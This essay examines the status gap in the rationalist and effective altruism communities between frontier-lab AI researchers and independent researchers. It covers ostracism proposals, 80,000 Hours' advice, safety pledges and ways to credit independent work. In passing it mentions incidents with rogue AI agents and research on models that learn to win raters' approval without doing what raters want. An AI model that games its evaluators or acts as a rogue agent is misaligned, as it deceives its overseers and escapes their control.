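The rationalist and effective altruism communities could narrow a status gap between lab researchers and independents by thinking less of people who work at frontier labs, or by giving people outside the labs more credit for work of the same quality. The gap itself draws newcomers towards labs, so either change would weaken the attraction. Most of the public argument has been about lowering the standing of lab work.

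### Proposals to lower the standing of lab work

In 2022 an EA Forum user asked why they kept meeting "so many damned capabilities researchers and AI salespeople" in the movement. The user argued that if people gain status among effective altruists by doing good, they should lose it by doing the opposite. The user assumed that effective altruists would ostracise a lobbyist for the nuclear arms industry, and thought that working to make AI more powerful was worse. The argument holds only if lab work speeds up dangerous development, esteem draws people into that work, and fewer people would do it if the community withdrew its esteem.

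That user was complaining about ordinary capabilities and sales jobs, and left out people who believe safety research requires some capabilities work. Joe Rogero's advice, posted in about 2025, covers safety jobs too. Several software engineers had asked Rogero whether to work at a frontier lab, and Rogero always said no. Rogero expects that helping with such research will usually be "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make". But Rogero was advising people about their own careers, and proposed no penalty for anyone who chose differently.

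In his open letter of October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio asked people who already had lab jobs to think honestly about whether their work was helping to bring humanity closer to disaster. He admitted that he had played down such warnings for years because he loved his work. He wrote that he was not passing judgement on those who stay, and accepted that they have far more information and resources than the public. He was also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

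Holly Elmore, who campaigns with the group PauseAI, wants people to cut ties with friends who work at AI labs, whereas a reader could follow Rogero's or Bengio's advice and still think highly of a friend at Anthropic. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), Elmore told lab employees to quit. In a farewell to the EA Forum, *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, she said she would not be friends with anyone who worked for a lab, or go to parties where she had to be nice to them.

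Oliver Habryka took a position between these in March 2023, replying to Eevee's post *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023). Eevee had overheard someone at a party tease a friend for working at a large AI safety organisation, and asked effective altruists not to judge individuals for doing safety work at a lab. Habryka replied that people's careers probably account for most of their effect on the world, so their standing should depend on their careers. He said he would respect people less for working on cutting-edge capabilities, and that they should not benefit from the community's trust and institutions unless they had a very good reason. He reacted differently to safety staff, but thought even worse of people who did capabilities work and called it safety. His reply scored +60 and Eevee's post −4, though some readers had first taken the post as a defence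 of capabilities work.

### Would disapproval slow the labs?

People who build more powerful models speed up development, but it is disputed whether safety staff do too. Rogero argues that the vast majority of the labs' safety work "enables or excuses continued scaling" without solving the hard problems. His best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It began as an alignment technique and turned out to make chatbots much easier to sell. 80,000 Hours accepts this example in its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, but guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall.

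If safety and capabilities work are so hard to separate, it is also hard to disapprove only of capabilities work. In the 2022 discussion, someone who appears to be Richard Ngo defended tolerance, arguing that a capabilities job was then one of the best ways to learn skills that safety research needs. Asked about it four years later, he wrote that the advocate of ostracism had been "significantly closer to the correct position than I was". But he thought it would have been better still to ask whether anyone could distinguish the two kinds of research clearly enough to know whom to ostracise.

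Most of the evidence that esteem draws people into lab jobs comes from what people have admitted about themselves, as Ngo did about joining OpenAI. The advocate of ostracism thought they might be vegan because of pressure from people they admired. 80,000 Hours' guide provides a little more evidence, listing "highly compensated and prestigious" among the advantages of a lab job. But much of that prestige, and all of the pay, comes from outside the two communities and would remain even if they disapproved.

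Søren Elverlin described meeting an Anthropic developer at a party during EA Global. The developer worked on capabilities and put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, but didn't seem to have thought much about safety. Elverlin offered this as a single data point. It suggests that in 2023 a person could work on capabilities and still go to the movement's parties, but it doesn't suggest that a colder welcome would have changed the developer's mind.

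How much disapproval could slow the labs depends on how many of their staff care what these communities think, which nobody seems to have counted. To take invented numbers, suppose 50 of a lab's 1,000 capabilities researchers care, as do 60 of the 100 people on its safety team. If disapproval made a fifth of those who care leave, the lab would lose 10 capabilities researchers, or 1% of the total, and could replace most of them. It would also lose 12 people from its safety team, or 12%. Unless people are careful to spare safety staff, disapproval will have the most effect on the safety team, where most of its advocates least want it.

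People do not always find out what kind of AI work someone does before criticizing them for it. Eevee told someone at a party "I work on AI" and was lambasted before being able to explain that the work wasn't cutting-edge. On LessWrong, one user wanted to "undercut the social status and moral prestige" of jobs in which AI developers make fortunes by endangering humanity. Someone who appears to be Habryka supported this for people responsible for building the most powerful systems, but worried that the stigma would spread to everyone associated with those people, which could include people trying to stop AI. The first user largely agreed, and had no objection to people who develop narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

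Disapproval can also drive away allies. One person who had given $30,000 to PauseAI, partly because of Elmore's earlier posts, replied to her farewell that they didn't think it was a good idea to write off people like them. Another reader thought Elmore might be right, and that people don't oppose lab jobs more openly mainly for fear of the social consequences. If so, a few outspoken critics could make it easier for others to say what they already think. However, effective altruists may be badly placed to start. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the companies, and wants humanists to take the lead instead.

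### If worried people leave

Critics of these proposals warn that labs would lose the employees who care most about safety. Commenters argued about this in 2026 in response to a pledge that Leo Gao of OpenAI had suggested for lab safety staff. One told Gao that such staff advance capabilities anyway and should just quit. Another replied that anyone who quits will be replaced by someone "a tiny bit less competent and a lot less risk-aware". This commenter thought that if large numbers had quit years earlier, the recent incidents with rogue AI agents would have happened about a year later, but at labs that no longer cared about safety. In that case, the commenter argued, the labs would have disclosed less and a pause would have been less likely.

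The first commenter objected that this leaves out what people do after they quit. Someone can put the same effort into fighting a company from outside, and the commenter thought Daniel Kokotajlo had done more good by leaving OpenAI than he could have done by staying. Another example is Joe Benton, who wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and whose move from Anthropic gave METR the skills that Anthropic lost. But Kokotajlo and Benton are unusually favourable cases. If an engineer who worries about safety quits to work for a bank, the lab has one fewer worried employee and safety work outside the lab gains nothing.

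How much a lab loses when worried employees leave also depends on how much influence they had. A commenter, Jason, asked Elmore whether their replacements might make things worse. She expected almost nothing to change at the labs, because she thought the companies would follow their own agenda whoever worked there, but she expected the movement outside to become clearer and "less impotent". Another reader found this surprising given how much the labs pay. Will Aldred answered that employees can be worth a lot to a company commercially without making it any safer.

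Jason also suspected that nearly everyone believes they influence others more than others influence them. That can't be true of everyone, because within any group the influence people exert must equal the influence they receive. Someone who joins a company of thousands to change its culture should therefore expect the company to influence them more than they influence it.

Employees have had some influence by acting together. In July 2026, 1,171 people at frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. They could not have signed as employees if they had all followed Bengio's advice. But they did not ask their own companies to slow down, and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, so signing probably took little courage.

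One reader of Rogero's advice argued that if the labs have even a 20% chance of building aligned superintelligence, a person who raises it to 20.01% has done something incredible. Another replied that nonprofits might have an 80% chance if they had enough time, and that the same person could be helping the labs build superintelligence first.

To compare the two effects, suppose there is a 90% chance that the labs get there first. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%. Raising the labs' 20% to 20.01% adds 0.009 percentage points. But each extra percentage point of probability that the labs get there first lowers the overall chance by 0.6 points, because it replaces an 80% chance with a 20% one. The new employee therefore does net harm if they raise the labs' chance of getting there first by more than 0.015 percentage points (0.009 ÷ 0.6). Nobody can measure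 effects that small, so whether people assume the benefit or the harm is larger will depend on how promising they think the labs' approach to alignment is.

The concern about replacements supports judging people by their role more than it supports treating all lab staff alike. 80,000 Hours points out that a person who gets an offer would probably do the job better than the next candidate. That is a reason to turn down capabilities work, but also a reason to accept safety work that actually reduces risk.

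### 80,000 Hours' advice

The 80,000 Hours guide to lab jobs says that such a job is the best thing some readers could do, and that others could do serious harm. It favours roles in safety research, some governance work, security, and the policies on when a company may release a model. It recommends avoiding the vast majority of lab jobs, including those in sales, communications and operations, because they mainly help the company succeed, unless the reader feels "awesome" about the company as a force for good.

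80,000 Hours also says that someone taking such a job should understand the risks very well, be less sensitive than average to social pressure and money, and be able to afford to quit. Once hired, they should keep friends and intellectual influences outside the company and keep checking what their work is used for. 80,000 Hours advises against taking a job mainly to influence the company's culture, and is fairly sympathetic to a rule against any job whose main effect is to speed up AI.

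80,000 Hours last revised the guide substantially in August 2024, long before the Hugging Face attack or Coxon's resignation. A newer 80,000 Hours page, *What should you do next?*, tells lab staff that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon", but doesn't say whether they should stay. It gives three examples of people from OpenAI using their influence, two of whom, Kokotajlo and Jade Leung of the UK's AI Security Institute, left the company.

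Critics think 80,000 Hours is too easy on the labs. Elmore accepts that advising people to join made some sense when the companies were small, but calls it "crazy" now that they have investors and are racing one another. One critic complained to 80,000 Hours staff that the job board listed positions at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety, including some that looked like lobbying or engineering support, without warning applicants about the companies' records. Another objected that the board relied on OpenAI's own descriptions of the jobs. 80,000 Hours has since added a note to the listings from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that links to its guide.

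Some EA Forum readers doubted that many people could meet its conditions. One had reported a bullying manager at a media company at 23. They won but quit straight afterwards, and called it the hardest thing they had ever done. Another had represented about 100 colleagues in a pay dispute and became so wary that they kept quiet for the rest of their time there. Both warned that standing up to an employer takes a very strong will. These were ordinary workplace disputes, and a lab employee who objects to a major release would be opposing much larger financial interests.

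None of this advice addresses how much the communities should respect the people who follow it. Replying to Elmore, Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that a lab job gives people a better platform for talking about AI's dangers, because outsiders can see that they have expertise. He thought a recent Google DeepMind paper on safety would have had much less effect on public debate if an unaffiliated group had written it. This argument for joining a lab depends on outsiders' respect for labs, and it would be weaker if audiences judged the work by itself.

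### Pledges

The 2022 advocate of ostracism, or someone who appears to be the same person, also suggested a compromise. This person ran a cryptocurrency venture group whose members promised to give away everything they made beyond $2 million after tax, and didn't expect anyone to trust the group's motives without such a promise. They wanted people in capabilities jobs to make specific commitments too, and to lose standing if they refused.

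Gao's pledge does something similar for safety staff. Signers would promise not to work on capabilities. Before taking on any project, even one described as safety, they would consider whether it would do more good than harm, and refuse it if not. They would also acknowledge that capabilities work or "fake safety" may earn them promotion and their colleagues' respect, and promise to resist these incentives. Gao later added a promise to stay in touch with people outside the labs whose views on safety they respect, and to let them criticise the signer's plans.

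Gao had followed roughly these rules for five years at OpenAI without formally promising to. The rules would have ruled out making RLHF work better, but they allowed Gao to study how it fails when a model learns to score well with raters without doing what the raters want.

The pledge could change lab employees' status both inside and outside the labs. Inside, employees who turned down a project could point to a promise that others had also made, so refusing might earn them some respect. Outside, rationalists and effective altruists could distinguish signers from other lab staff, which general disapproval of the labs doesn't do.

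It would be easy to evade, because signers decide for themselves whether a project does more good than harm. One commenter feared that it would give signers another motive to persuade themselves that their work was harmless. A signer could also consult only outsiders who were likely to agree. Another commenter proposed a version that would allow some capabilities work if the overall benefit was large enough. A third preferred Gao's version, because people tend to overestimate the good they do and underestimate how much they speed up AI, and a strict rule partly corrects for this.

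As an alternative to Gao's pledge, one commenter suggested pledging never to seek work at a company developing frontier AI. The commenter thought safety researchers face particularly bad incentives at companies that put capabilities first. They did not oppose Gao's pledge, and thought both pledges would be especially useful if many people signed, because everyone would then know that their peers were worried enough to act.

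Observers may now wonder whether the labs turned down an independent researcher who has never worked at one. With this pledge, they would know that a signer had promised not to apply. Breaking the promise would be easy to notice, since most people's employers are public. But someone who could never get an offer gives up nothing by signing, so a signature isn't much evidence of sacrifice. The wording would also need to make clear whether the pledge rules out working for a lab as a contractor or joining a start-up that begins training frontier models a year later. It's unclear, too, whether the pledge would cover METR's team at Anthropic, who are not employees but have similar access.

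One sceptic didn't expect many people to keep either kind of promise. They thought "the Turner affair" had shown how lightly people take similar pledges. They were apparently referring to the response to Alex Turner's attempt to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon.

Others suggested that lab employees could make up for speeding up AI by donating part of their salaries to safety. Critics replied that a safety researcher who funds more safety research may be repeating the same mistake. One critic proposed that lab staff give everything they earn above about $100,000 a year to a random, ineffective charity, since donating to causes they love gives people a reason to keep earning. This would remove much of the financial temptation, but few people are likely to volunteer.

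### Raising the standing of independents

The communities could also give independent researchers more credit without condemning anyone at a lab. People who disagree about whether Anthropic does more harm than good could all support this, because it only requires that similar work earn similar respect. But conferences have a limited number of speaking slots, so some lab staff would lose theirs. Labs would also lose some worried employees if outside work became more attractive, though probably fewer than if those employees' friends shunned them.

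The communities could judge work without seeing the author's name, as computer science conferences do. Experiments suggest that this reduces the advantage of a famous employer in at least some settings. *Decentralising EA* proposed it for choosing conference speakers, but neither the Centre for Effective Altruism nor MATS seems to have tried it. It would work best for newcomers' writing, since judges would recognise the work of many established researchers anyway. An experiment on an unreleased model would also reveal the author's employer.

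**Inviting speakers for stated results.** An organiser could publish a sentence beside each speaker's name saying which result or argument earned the invitation. Nobody seems to have proposed or tried this. It would take almost no effort, and an organiser who struggled to write the sentence might realise that they had really invited the speaker because of their employer. It might also reduce undeserved deference on policy, because the audience would see that Neel Nanda, for example, was there for his work on interpretability. Organisers could avoid naming a result by writing phrases like "a leading voice on alignment". The practice would also favour experimental results over theory, because they are easier to state in a sentence. Open speaker applications are a milder measure that organisers have tried. At the EAGx conference in New York, applications brought in many people whom the team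 would not have thought to ask.

Funders could give independents longer grants. A theorist on a three-year grant could work for 33 months before having to reapply, instead of nine on a one-year grant, and could more safely spend two years on an idea before having anything to show. No funder seems to have proposed or tried this specifically to improve independents' standing. But the same money would support fewer people. The Transformative AI Fund's first $1 million would pay for about 23 one-year grants of its predecessor's average size, but only seven or eight lasting three years. If funders can't tell good theory from bad at the start, they would be committing more money to each person based on first impressions. They could reduce that risk by paying someone to read the work closely halfway through.

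**Crediting people who declined offers.** The communities could give researchers who turn down a lab on principle some of the recognition that people now get for resigning. Nobody seems to have proposed or tried this either, although the pledge not to seek lab jobs comes close. Researchers could show their offer letters to a trusted third party, which would confirm the refusal without publishing the salary. But some researchers might apply for jobs they didn't want in order to refuse them. People who never applied would get no credit, and the labs' hiring managers would decide which independent researchers could earn it.
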